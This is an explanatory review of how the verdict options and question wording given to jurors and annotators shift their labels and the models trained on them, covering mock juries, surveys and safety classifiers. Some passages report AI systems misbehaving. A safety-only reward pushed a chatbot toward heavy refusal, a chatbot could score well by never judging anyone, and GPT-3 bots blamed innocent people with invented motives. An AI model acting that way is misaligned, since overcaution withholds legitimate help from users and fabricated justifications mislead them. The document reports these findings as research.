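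Until recently, Scottish juries could acquit with a verdict of either "not guilty" or "not proven". The two verdicts had the same legal effect, and no statute defined the difference. "Not proven" resembled a no-fault option in that it convicted nobody, but jurors who chose it mostly meant that the evidence was insufficient, which is the fourth meaning of "no one is to blame" set out earlier.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019, describes the largest experiment on the not proven verdict. The polling company Ipsos MORI and three law professors recruited 969 people, 863 of whom deliberated in 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a filmed rape or assault trial of about an hour, then had up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict. Half the juries could choose guilty, not guilty or not proven, and the other half could choose only guilty or not guilty. The researchers also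 varied the size of the jury (12 or 15) and whether it needed a simple majority or unanimity.

Jurors recorded their views before they talked to each other, and these answers are the closest to an annotator's. With three verdicts available, 28% favoured guilty, 23% not guilty and 50% not proven (figures are rounded). With two, 38% favoured guilty and 62% not guilty. If the two groups held similar opinions, about a fifth of the people who would have chosen "not proven" chose "guilty" without that option, and the rest chose "not guilty". After deliberation, 22% favoured guilty with three verdicts and 31% with two, a similar gap.

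The guilty rate in these figures also depends heavily on how a dataset builder removes the "not proven" category. Offering all three verdicts and counting "not proven" as an acquittal gives a rate of 28%, while offering only guilty and not guilty gives 38%. Offering all three and then discarding the "not proven" answers gives 55%, since 28 of the remaining 51 points are for guilty. Discarding those answers therefore produces a much higher rate of blame than asking people to choose between the other two verdicts.

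The effect on individual jurors is harder to explain than Vidmar's result. A juror who thinks the prosecution has not proved its case should acquit under either list of verdicts, because both forms of acquittal set the accused free. Some jurors evidently did not reason this way, perhaps because "not guilty" sounded to them like a declaration of innocence, which they were unwilling to make about someone they thought had probably committed the crime. In the Scottish Government's questionnaire, 70% of participants said that "not proven" was the right verdict when they believed the accused was guilty but the evidence did not prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Alternatively, the words "not proven" may have reminded jurors of the standard of proof, in which case a label can make people more careful even when they don't choose it.

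Earlier experiments give the finding only modest support. Of four published studies that the Scottish Government reviewed, one found significantly fewer convictions when "not proven" was available. The others tended in the same direction, but the differences could have been due to chance. Results also differ on whether people who favour "not proven" think guilt is more likely than people who favour "not guilty" do. In one study, the first group put the likelihood of guilt at 58 on average and the second put it at 39. Another study found no significant difference between the two groups.

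In the 2019 experiment, the difference between two and three verdicts after deliberation was statistically significant for the assault trial (25% against 13% favouring guilty) but not for the rape trial (37% against 30%). The experiment found no effect on the verdicts of whole juries. Three of the 32 juries offered two verdicts convicted, as did four of the 32 offered three, but a sample of 64 juries could have revealed only a large difference.

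Of the 26 mock juries that acquitted when all three verdicts were available, 24 chose "not proven". In real Scottish courts in 2017–18, that verdict accounted for 17% of acquittals overall and 35% in cases of rape and attempted rape. The researchers had deliberately made the evidence in both mock trials finely balanced, which probably explains much of the gap. In *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, Lorimer reports that JUSTICE Scotland, a legal reform organisation, responded that the findings should not be the basis for changing the verdicts, the size of the jury or the majority required for a verdict.

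The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict through the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which became law in October of that year. According to the Scottish Government's *The not proven verdict and related reforms*, the verdict has been unavailable in all new criminal trials since 1 January 2026. In the announcement *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, said the verdict was widely misunderstood, denied closure to complainers and could stigmatise the accused.

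Court records won't easily show how abolishing the "not proven" verdict affected convictions, because the majority needed to convict rose from eight of 15 jurors to ten on the same day in January 2026. The mock juries suggest that removing "not proven" makes jurors readier to convict, while requiring a higher majority makes conviction harder.

More convictions would not necessarily mean worse verdicts. The University of Glasgow's *Beyond doubt*, which argues for abolishing the "not proven" verdict, points out that it may acquit guilty people as well as protect innocent ones. The mock trials can't settle this because they had no correct answer to check verdicts against. Similarly, a lower rate of blame in a dataset could mean that fewer people are wrongly blamed, that more are wrongly excused, or both.

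### Neutrality or saved effort

Survey researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. People who answer "don't know" or pick the middle of a scale may have no view or a balanced one, or they may be choosing an answer that spares them from thinking.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser presented evidence for the first view in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. They put the same question to random halves of a sample, with and without the extra option. About three people in ten gave an opinion on an obscure farm trade bill when "don't know" wasn't offered, but only about one in ten did when it was. Most of the opinions in the first group were therefore guesses prompted by the question. Schuman and Presser also found that many people chose a middle answer when it was offered, but the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same.

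The psychologist Jon Krosnick defends the second view. He argues that answering a question well takes effort and that many respondents settle for an answer that is good enough, which he calls satisficing. In a 2002 analysis of several surveys, he and his colleagues found that people with less education chose "no opinion" options more often than others did, and that more people chose them late in a questionnaire than early. If offering the option had filtered out people who were guessing, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time, but they were not.

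Both accounts can be true of the same option, and which one matters more probably depends on the question. Few people know anything about a farm trade bill, so "don't know" is usually an honest answer. Anyone who has read about the two sisters can form some view of them, but an annotator who is paid by the item and has 200 more stories to read has a reason to choose "more information needed" instead, because it fits almost any story.

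A dataset builder can check whether annotators choose the option to save effort. Many of them probably do if they use it more towards the end of a session, or scatter it over stories that others find easy. If they agree on which stories need it and can name the missing fact, they are recording something about the stories. Asking them which way they lean would also help, since it would record both their doubt and their judgment.

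The jury experiments provide a check on Schuman and Presser's finding about balance. Among Vidmar's jurors who chose one of the two extreme verdicts, the balance barely changed: half convicted when all four verdicts were available, and 46% convicted when only those two were. The change was larger in the Scottish experiment. Among people who chose "guilty" or "not guilty", 55% chose "guilty" when "not proven" was available and 38% did when it wasn't, because "not proven" had drawn far more people from "not guilty" than from "guilty". Dataset builders can't assume that a middle category draws equally from both sides, particularly when it is closer in meaning to one of them.

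### A fixed list against free answers

*On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung and Demberg, 2024) reports a comparison that is closer to annotators' working conditions, although the task did not involve morality. Crowd workers had to say how two neighbouring passages of text were related. For example, given "John missed the bus" and "He was late to work", a worker might insert "therefore" to mark the second as a result of the first.

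In the original dataset, workers typed any connecting word that fitted and, if the word was ambiguous, chose a clearer one from a short list. Yung and Demberg had workers label all of the roughly 6,500 items again, but these workers had to choose from 28 connecting words. At least ten people labelled each item.

Workers agreed less when they chose labels from a fixed list than when they typed freely. On average, the most popular label for an item received 40% of the answers with the list and 51% with free typing. The number of different labels per item was 6.3 with the list and 4.3 without it. Workers typing freely relied on a few common relations, and they used two of these, "result" and simple conjunction, twice as often as workers with the list did.

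Yung and Demberg attribute this to the list reminding people of relations they would not have thought of. In support of this explanation, all 60 workers who had done enough items under both methods used a wider range of labels with the list. But the two rounds took place about three years apart, and only the first removed poorly performing workers as it went, so careless answers may account for some of the extra variety.

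In a moral dataset, "no one at fault" could be one of the answers that people easily forget. An annotator who writes a free comment about the sisters may go straight to which of them behaved worse, and a list with a no-fault option would at least remind the annotator that neither may be at fault. This would be a reason to list rare verdicts even when few people use them. It doesn't justify forced choice in general, since a list of two answers leaves out possibilities that a list of 28 would remind people of.

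### Which way a missing option pushes people

Removing a verdict option lowered the conviction rate in the murder experiments and raised it in the Scottish one because different kinds of options were removed. Vidmar's jurors lost the milder ways of convicting, and more than half of those affected chose to acquit the defendant rather than convict him of first-degree murder. The Scottish jurors lost one of their two ways of acquitting, and most of those affected switched to the other, but a minority convicted.

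By the same reasoning, a dataset builder who drops "slightly wrong" and keeps "seriously wrong" and "not wrong" may record less blame. Dropping "unclear" from a list that also has "wrong" and "not wrong" may produce somewhat more blame. Dropping "no one at fault" from the forum's verdicts should have a larger effect than either, because an annotator who blames neither sister would then have no equivalent of "not guilty" to choose.

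Mock-jury experiments are good evidence that changing the list of verdicts can change people's answers about the same case, but much weaker evidence of how large the change would be among crowd annotators. Mock jurors hear an hour of evidence on a single case and receive instructions about the standard of proof, whereas an annotator may read a paragraph, usually with no such standard, and move on within a minute. Mock jurors are also asked to imagine that their verdict will send someone to prison, a reason for caution that hardly applies to labeling a stranger's forum post. Without it, annotators might be less reluctant than Vidmar's jurors to choose the harsher verdict when the milder ones are missing.

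Another difference is that jurors deliberate. In the Scottish experiment, 20% of jurors favoured guilty after discussion if their jury had to be unanimous, against 32% if it needed only a simple majority, mostly because people in the minority gave way. Annotators normally work alone, and a dataset builder combines their answers afterwards, so nobody has to give way. Whether a shift in individual answers changes the final label depends on how close the vote was. If votes to convict rise from 28% to 38%, the majority is still for acquittal, but a rise from 45% to 55% would reverse the label a model learns from.

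## Retraining experiments that change the question put to annotators

A change in annotators' answers may not carry over to a model trained on them. To test whether it does, researchers can have people label the same items with a different question or screen layout, then train one model on each set of answers.

Two teams published such experiments in 2023, one about broken rules and one about offensive tweets. Their results are good evidence that the question put to annotators can change a model's verdicts. But both teams trained small models that are now obsolete, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current chatbot.

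### The same rule, asked about in two ways

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules. An item breaks a rule if it has any one of three features. They collected 2,000 items for each rule: photographs of outfits, meals and dogs, and comments from online forums.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when workers were asked about features |
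|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

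In the descriptive condition, workers on Mechanical Turk answered yes or no for each feature and never saw the rule. The team then computed the verdict, counting a single yes as a violation. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty workers labelled each item in each condition. Both groups could answer only "yes" or "no", so the experiment changes the question but not the categories.

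The rules depend only on the three features, so the two methods should give the same verdicts. But in all four settings, the computed verdicts included more violations. The difference was largest on items that people disagreed about. The two conditions differed significantly for 37.8% of meals, and for 63.3% of meals where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels were in the minority. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of comments overall.

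The team picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so a random sample would contain more clear cases and probably show a smaller gap. It also released the jobs for each condition in successive batches, which protects less well against differences between the groups of workers than random assignment does. But differences in the workers' age and gender did not explain the result.

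A lack of context does not seem to explain why the descriptive group's answers differed from the normative group's. Only the normative group knew that the dog rule was about flats, where a dog that seems average in a park may seem large, but that knowledge should, if anything, have made them stricter. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested a third condition, which asked about the features and described the context, for example by mentioning small indoor spaces. The answers still differed significantly from the normative ones in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers. For comments, the share of items with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%, so the context did not bring the two groups closer.

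### From the labels to the models

The team trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the photographs, and ALBERT, a small language model, on the comments. Each model learned from the workers' individual answers to predict the share of people who see a violation.

Suppose 60% of the descriptive labels for a meal imply a violation, but only 42% of the normative labels do. A model trained on the descriptive labels learns a probability near 0.6, and one trained on the normative labels learns a probability near 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first model predicts a violation. A constant gap of 18 points would reverse the verdict on every meal with a descriptive share between 50% and 68%, but would not change the verdict on clearer cases.

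Balagopalan and colleagues tested both kinds of model on new items, with the normative labels as the correct answers. In all four settings, the model trained on descriptive labels had a higher false-positive rate, meaning it more often reported a violation where the workers who were asked directly saw none. It was also less accurate. On average, the loss of accuracy matched that from adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data or removing 50 to 95% of the data.

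The comparison with noise is more useful for judging the size of the loss than for explaining it. Random label errors go in both directions, so a model with enough examples can average many of them out. Descriptive labels err mostly towards finding a violation, so collecting more of them would not remove the error.

The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to blame. The text models' performance varied widely, and for some of them the loss of accuracy was significant in an unpaired test but not in a paired one. ALBERT had also already been trained on Civil Comments, the source of the 2,000 comments. Both versions of the model therefore started with the same training on toxicity, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

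Whether the descriptive models were too harsh depends on which set of human answers is right. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to automate people's judgments should reproduce the judgments people actually make, and that their workers were not obviously making mistakes. Someone who wrote the pet rule could reply that a large dog breaks it, so a worker who calls a dog large but lets it stay is ignoring the rule. Neither side can prove its case because "large" is so vague. If the rule set a limit of 20 kilograms, the reply would be much stronger, and it would be better to compute the verdict from the dog's weight.

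### Why the direct question produced fewer violations

Part of the gap could come from arithmetic. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance of saying yes to each of the three features, and that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one yes is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

A worker who forms one overall impression of the meal might have only one 10% chance of finding a violation. Joining three answers with "or" therefore means that a mistake or close call on any one question can produce a violation. The effect shrinks if the same workers tend to say yes to everything, and it disappears if the three answers are always the same.

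This can't be the whole explanation, because combining the answers doesn't change them, and workers in the normative condition reported 11 of the 12 single features less often than workers in the descriptive condition did. The "or" rule would still magnify such a shift. If the direct question lowered the chance of a yes from 10% to 8% for each of three features, the chance of at least one yes, and so of a violation, would fall by five points, from 27.1% to 22.1%.

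The answers about single features are imperfect evidence, though, because workers in the normative condition marked the features as reasons for a verdict they gave on the same screen. Someone who had just approved a dog could hardly call it aggressive, and someone who had rejected it for its size might see no need to mention its coat. When Balagopalan and colleagues put the features before the verdict for a subsample of items, the verdicts did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that the order of the questions produced the gap, but it doesn't show how the same workers would have described the dogs with no verdict to justify. Asking whether an item followed the rule, rather than whether it broke it, also made no significant difference.

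The team suggests that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer is a verdict, since a mistaken finding of violation may harm someone, whereas a mistake about sugar only misdescribes a meal. Workers would then treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad when describing, but treat a false accusation as worse than a missed violation when judging. This would raise the threshold for blame in the cost formula given earlier.

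This explanation accounts for the direction of the gap better than for how its size varied. Workers should be most afraid of condemning someone unfairly when they judge outfits and comments, because those judgments accuse a person, yet the gap was largest for meals and dogs. Sugar content and a dog's temperament may be hard to judge from a photograph, which would leave workers more close calls to settle in the item's favour.

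An experimenter could test whether fear of a false accusation is the cause by keeping the photographs and the rule the same and varying the consequences. The experimenter would tell some workers that an owner who breaks the rule gets a reminder, and others that the owner must give up the dog. If it is the cause, the second group should find fewer violations, just as Kaplan and Simon's students acquitted more often when the only guilty verdict available carried a heavier sentence.

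Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately left out features that depend on reading a person's mind, so none of the four rules requires a judgment about anyone's intentions. A violation in their data is therefore closer to wrongness than to blame. Still, some moral datasets derive verdicts in a similar way. Moral Stories labels an action immoral because it breaks a stated norm. A dataset builder could likewise ask whether the sister in the contraceptive story refused a request for help, or criticised the person who made it, and count either as fault. If the result carries over, annotators asked directly "Was she at fault?" would blame her less often, and so would a model trained on their answers.

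### Five layouts for the same two questions

Annotators' answers can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators relabel 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, randomly assigning each annotator to one of five screen layouts. All the annotators read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and could apply both labels to one tweet. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each layout.

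| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

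The highest rate of hate speech is a quarter above the lowest, although the tweets and definitions were the same. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them focus on the difference. Kern and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they suspect that most dataset builders use the single screen because it needs the fewest clicks.

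When annotators went through all their tweets twice, each label was more common in the first pass than in the second. Tiredness is one possible reason. In a follow-up study summarised in Beck's (2025) dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

Kern and colleagues report figures from an earlier experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) that also compared one screen with two. On a single screen, annotators labelled 41.3% of tweets hate speech and 40.0% offensive. With two screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when the offensive language question came first. The single screen produced the most offensive-language labels in this experiment but the fewest in the 2023 one. A dataset builder therefore can't assume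 that a layout that lowered the rate of accusations in one project will lower it in the next.

Kern and colleagues then trained versions of BERT on the answers from each layout and compared their predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. For offensive language, the models from the four split layouts agreed closely with one another, at 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen model agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75, which is the experiment's clearest evidence that layout affected a model's predictions. For hate speech, agreement between models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no layout stood out.

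The models agreed about hate speech more than the annotators did. When the team took the most common label for each tweet in each layout, agreement between layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60. With three annotators per tweet, much of that disagreement is probably chance, and training on thousands of tweets can average it out. Two sets of labels may therefore differ more than the models trained on them.

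Each model also did no better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from the others. This counts against a large effect, because a model that had learned its layout's standard should have done best on that layout's labels. However, the test used balanced accuracy, which could hide a shift. It averages a model's success on tweets with the label and tweets without it, so a model that flags more tweets can gain on the first group what it loses on the second. Kern and colleagues do not report how many tweets each model flagged, so their experiment does not show whether a layout that produced more hate speech labels also produced a model readier to find hate speech. The false-positive rates in the rule-violation experiment address that question directly.

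### Changing the question in preference data

Changing the question can also change which of two options annotators choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple grid game. They asked one group the neutral question of which path they preferred, a second which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making.

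The last two questions can have different answers. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing one, but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. The same distinction applies to moral judgments, since a careless driver who hits nobody makes as bad a decision as one who kills a pedestrian.

With nine people per question, asking about immediate outcomes moved their choices significantly towards outcomes. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift that could have been chance. The team then used each set of answers to train an algorithm to learn a reward function, which scores moves in the game. Both specific questions led to near-perfect play more often than the neutral one. In a follow-up that added random events to the game, neither specific question moved people significantly towards the standard it was meant to encourage. The experiment shows that wording can affect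 what an algorithm learns, but the groups were tiny and nobody was judging a person.

Two older experiments changed the form of the question about chatbot replies. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 with direct choices between the same replies. Choices inferred from people's scores disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of comparisons, counting ties as a third possible answer. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of several replies from a small language model.

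People then judged the selected replies. When they chose between replies, the system trained on choices beat the unassisted language model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the choice-trained system led by 4 points and the score-trained system by 5. Each system did better relative to the other when people used the format it had learned from. Kern and colleagues' models showed no such advantage. Switching between scores and choices may change what people pay attention to more than moving a question to another screen does. People in this experiment gave higher scores to denser replies but cared more about accuracy when they compared two.

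*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found much less difference with Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model. On RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two replies, the best model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and the best one trained only on choices reached 92.7%. But the same annotators scored both replies just before choosing between them, so their choices probably followed their scores. The two formats could differ more if separate groups used them, as in the test on rule violations. RewardBench could also miss a change in how readily the model blames people, because it only measures how well the model picks the better reply.

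### The missing experiment with large language models

A literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changed a question about blame or rule-breaking, kept the cases the same, and retrained a large language model on each set of answers. In related work, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference labels partly reflect how the question was phrased, and that detecting this requires equivalent items worded differently. In two human-feedback datasets, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

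Models that are already trained also answer descriptive and normative questions differently. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), which concerns the equal treatment of groups, found that Qwen3-32B switched between "equal" and "not equal" in 36% of scenarios when the question changed from one kind to the other. This effect comes from how the model is asked, not from training labels.

Language models now supply many labels, and their answers also depend on the layout. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment under 12 task designs. In that experiment, asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the rate at which people labeled tweets offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but it raised the models' rate by 2.7 points. A developer who tests a layout on people could therefore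 misjudge even the direction of its effect on models' labels. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on these labels and name that as the next step.

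## Retraining experiments that add, remove or remap a category

Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question but kept the same two answers, while other teams have changed the set of answers and trained a model on the result. Most of these teams work on safety classifiers, which flag harmful messages to and from a chatbot. Companies differ in how much borderline material they allow, so classifier builders have a practical reason to try a middle category. Chatbot developers have run related experiments with ties and degrees of preference.

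### One ambiguous category, mapped two ways

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of chatbot conversations built at NVIDIA. Twelve annotators marked conversations as safe, as one of several kinds of harm, or as "needs caution". The team added "needs caution" so that annotators wouldn't have to call an ambiguous request unsafe, which would lead a system to block it. A company could then decide whether to block such requests.

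The team trained two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on this data. They relabeled "needs caution" as "unsafe" for the "defensive" version and as "safe" for the "permissive" version. Both versions used the same starting model and conversations, which makes the pair an unusually clean test of remapping. About 13% of the dataset's labels are "needs caution", so counting them as unsafe raises the share of unsafe labels from 48% to 61%.

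| Test set | F1, defensive | F1, permissive | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The F1 score, which Scruples uses, balances false alarms against missed cases, so it depends on the threshold at which the model assigns a label. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the model's probabilities separate unsafe from safe items across all thresholds.

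The two versions differ by up to nine points in F1 but hardly at all in AUPRC. They were about equally good at telling which items were worse but set the cutoff in different places, as expected from the arithmetic of thresholds when a category is remapped. A company with the defensive model could therefore probably have obtained something close to the permissive one by raising the threshold, without retraining.

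The defensive model's lead on the Aegis test set is partly due to how the test defines "unsafe". The set contains 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous conversations, and according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations always count the ambiguous ones as unsafe. If both models followed their training labels perfectly, the defensive model would score 1, while the permissive model would miss those 148 and score 0.90.

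The mapping made almost no difference on obvious cases. In a test of severe risks, the defensive model flagged all 100 prompts and the permissive model flagged 98. Similarly, the list of verdicts influenced Kaplan and Simon's students mainly when the evidence was unclear.

### A middle category made from two models' disagreement

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen Team describes classifiers that label content as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context and content that different applications' policies treat differently. Few of the team's more than one million training examples had this label, so the team used a four-step process to assign it to more of them.

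1. The team split its training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A it trained two models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. One model, called strict, tended to answer "unsafe", and the other, called loose, tended to answer "safe".
3. Both models labelled half B. Where they agreed, their answer became the label. Where they disagreed, the label became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that every example had a new label.

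A larger model then helped to correct errors in the labels before the final training.

The method relies on an effect the team noticed in early tests. When it doubled the number of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model changed its label for some borderline items from "unsafe" to "safe". Elkan's formula predicts this. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds that an item is unsafe, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new data is equivalent to a threshold of two thirds on the old. Doubling the unsafe examples would lower the equivalent threshold to one third. If the strict and loose models had used those two mixes, "controversial" would have meant roughly that the probability of harm was between one third and two thirds.

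The report describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples and the loose model as the one trained with extra unsafe examples, the reverse of what the early tests would suggest. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the descriptions. If so, the controversial labels are unaffected, because the two models disagree about the same items whatever they are called. But anyone who followed the description to build a strict classifier would probably get a lenient one.

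Most of these labels therefore record disagreement between two models, which may not match disagreement between people. In the imaginary vote on the two sisters, 46 of 100 judges ruled against the narrator. A model could predict a verdict on that story with high confidence and label it clear, or have low confidence on a story where all 100 judges agree.

### What the third category changed

When a company uses Qwen3Guard, it decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for two sizes of the model on users' requests in English. The averages for each mode come from the Qwen Team's scores on seven test sets.

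| Test set | 8B, strict | 8B, loose | 4B with only two categories | 4B, strict | 4B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

When controversial requests count as safe, the 8B model gains 13.9 points on ToxicChat and loses 15.4 on Aegis. The model is the same in both modes, so the difference comes from the test sets. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation count more borderline material as safe, whereas the Aegis test counts ambiguous conversations as unsafe, so no single line between safe and unsafe can fit all three.

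The 8B model's headline average of 90.0 is higher than its average in either mode because the team used the better mode's score for each test set. That is reasonable for a company that knows its own policy and can pick the matching mode, but it is less fair as a comparison with classifiers that had only one mode. One of those classifiers, PolyGuard, averaged 87.0, higher than the 8B model in either mode alone.

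The results for the 4B model come closest to a real retraining experiment, since the team trained it with and without the third category. With the mode fixed, the category did not improve the average score on users' requests, but it let one model serve both a strict policy and a lenient one. On chatbots' replies, strict mode scored about one point higher on average than the model with two categories (83.1 against 82.2).

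On all three individual test sets, the two-category model's F1 score is closer to the strict-mode score than to the loose-mode score. The model probably labeled more of the borderline requests unsafe because it had no third category for them. F1 scores can't confirm this, because they don't show how many requests each version flagged.

In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) present a competing classifier and object that "controversial" lumps all uncertain content together, so a company must accept or reject all of it. Their model outputs a probability that content is unsafe, and the company sets its own threshold. This is a good objection to Qwen3Guard's labels, because a category derived from two thresholds carries less information than the probability would. The objection is weaker against a middle category that annotators choose themselves. An annotator may pick "controversial" because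 the answer depends on a missing fact or on whose values apply, and a probability of 0.5 would not convey either reason.

The Qwen Team also used its classifier to train a chatbot. Under the first scoring rule, the chatbot received one point if the classifier labelled both its reasoning and its reply safe, and zero otherwise, so "controversial" counted the same as "unsafe". Training under this rule raised the chatbot's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful requests from 12.9% to 96.6% when it answered without showing its reasoning. A second rule that also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%. With this rule, an independent classifier rated 98.1% of the replies safe, up from 64.7% before training.

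The team did not try the first rule with "controversial" counted as safe, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mapping from the effect of rewarding only safety. Similarly, a chatbot that loses points for unfair blame but gains none for useful moral judgments can score well by never judging anybody.

### Three bots with one verdict each, or nearly

In 2022, the artist Morry Kolman and the developer Alex Petros trained three copies of GPT-3 on comments from r/AmItheAsshole and put them on a website where visitors could submit their own stories. According to the Hugging Face dataset card *Are You The Asshole Training Data*, they kept only comments that opened with a clear verdict. They trained one model on all of these comments, a second only on those that found the narrator at fault, and a third only on those that cleared the narrator.

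In an interview in Tech Brew's *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?*, Kolman recalled a test in which someone had made soup for a sick friend, who enjoyed it. The second model found the cook at fault and called it "bullshit soup advice". When people had saved a child from drowning, the model often accused them of wanting praise.

Kolman and Petros's project is a demonstration, as they intended. Vice's *Are You the Asshole?* quotes Kolman as saying that it was about the bias and motivated reasoning an AI learns from bad data. They published funny examples but no rates of blame on a shared set of stories. The result was also nearly guaranteed, because a model trained on data with only one verdict minimizes its loss by giving that verdict to every story, however innocent the narrator is.

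The accusations about praise are more interesting than the verdicts because they show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model reached its verdict by weighing the facts. Every comment in the training data gave its verdict before its reasons, and the second model supplied a reason for blame even when there was hardly any. Removing "no one at fault" from a dataset might have a similar but milder effect, leading a model to explain why somebody must be to blame.

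### Training with ties

In preference data, the closest thing to a middle category is a tie, and developers often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta discarded pairs of similar replies when it trained its Llama 3 models. They tested the effect of keeping ties in the training data.

Their experiments use direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It normally assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, in which one of the two replies always wins. Chen and colleagues replaced this with older formulas that allow a draw. In one of them, from 1967, a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds some amount α:

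P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − α))).

The chance that B beats A has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The team set α so that two replies with equal scores tie half the time. Training pushes the scores apart when the label is a clear preference and pulls them together when it is a tie.

For the main test, the team had a model translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times and scored the translations' quality automatically. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tied pair. The team trained some models on clear pairs alone and others on both kinds, then checked how well the models' scores identified each kind of pair for new sentences.

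| Training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Clear and tied pairs, usual formula | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Clear and tied pairs, formula with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The model trained without ties was usually almost certain that one of two nearly equal translations was better. Adding ties corrected much of this false confidence, but also made the model miss more of the clear differences. The ties made the translations worse with the usual formula but not with the new ones.

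The tied pairs came from an automatic score, so nobody judged whether the two translations were equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also lacked human-labelled data with ties and lists this as a limitation. Human ties may be messier, since people can call a tie when both replies are fine, when both are bad, or when they don't want to make the effort to choose.

For moral verdicts, keeping the ties, like Chatbot Arena's half-wins, can stop a chatbot from favouring one of two accusations but can't teach it to avoid both. Discarding the ties could be worse, because only comparisons in which an annotator took a side would remain.

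### Training on how much better a reply is

Some datasets also record how strong a preference is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information. To keep the two apart, developers must decide how much more weight to give a strong preference, and they have usually set these weights by hand, as Meta did for Llama 2.

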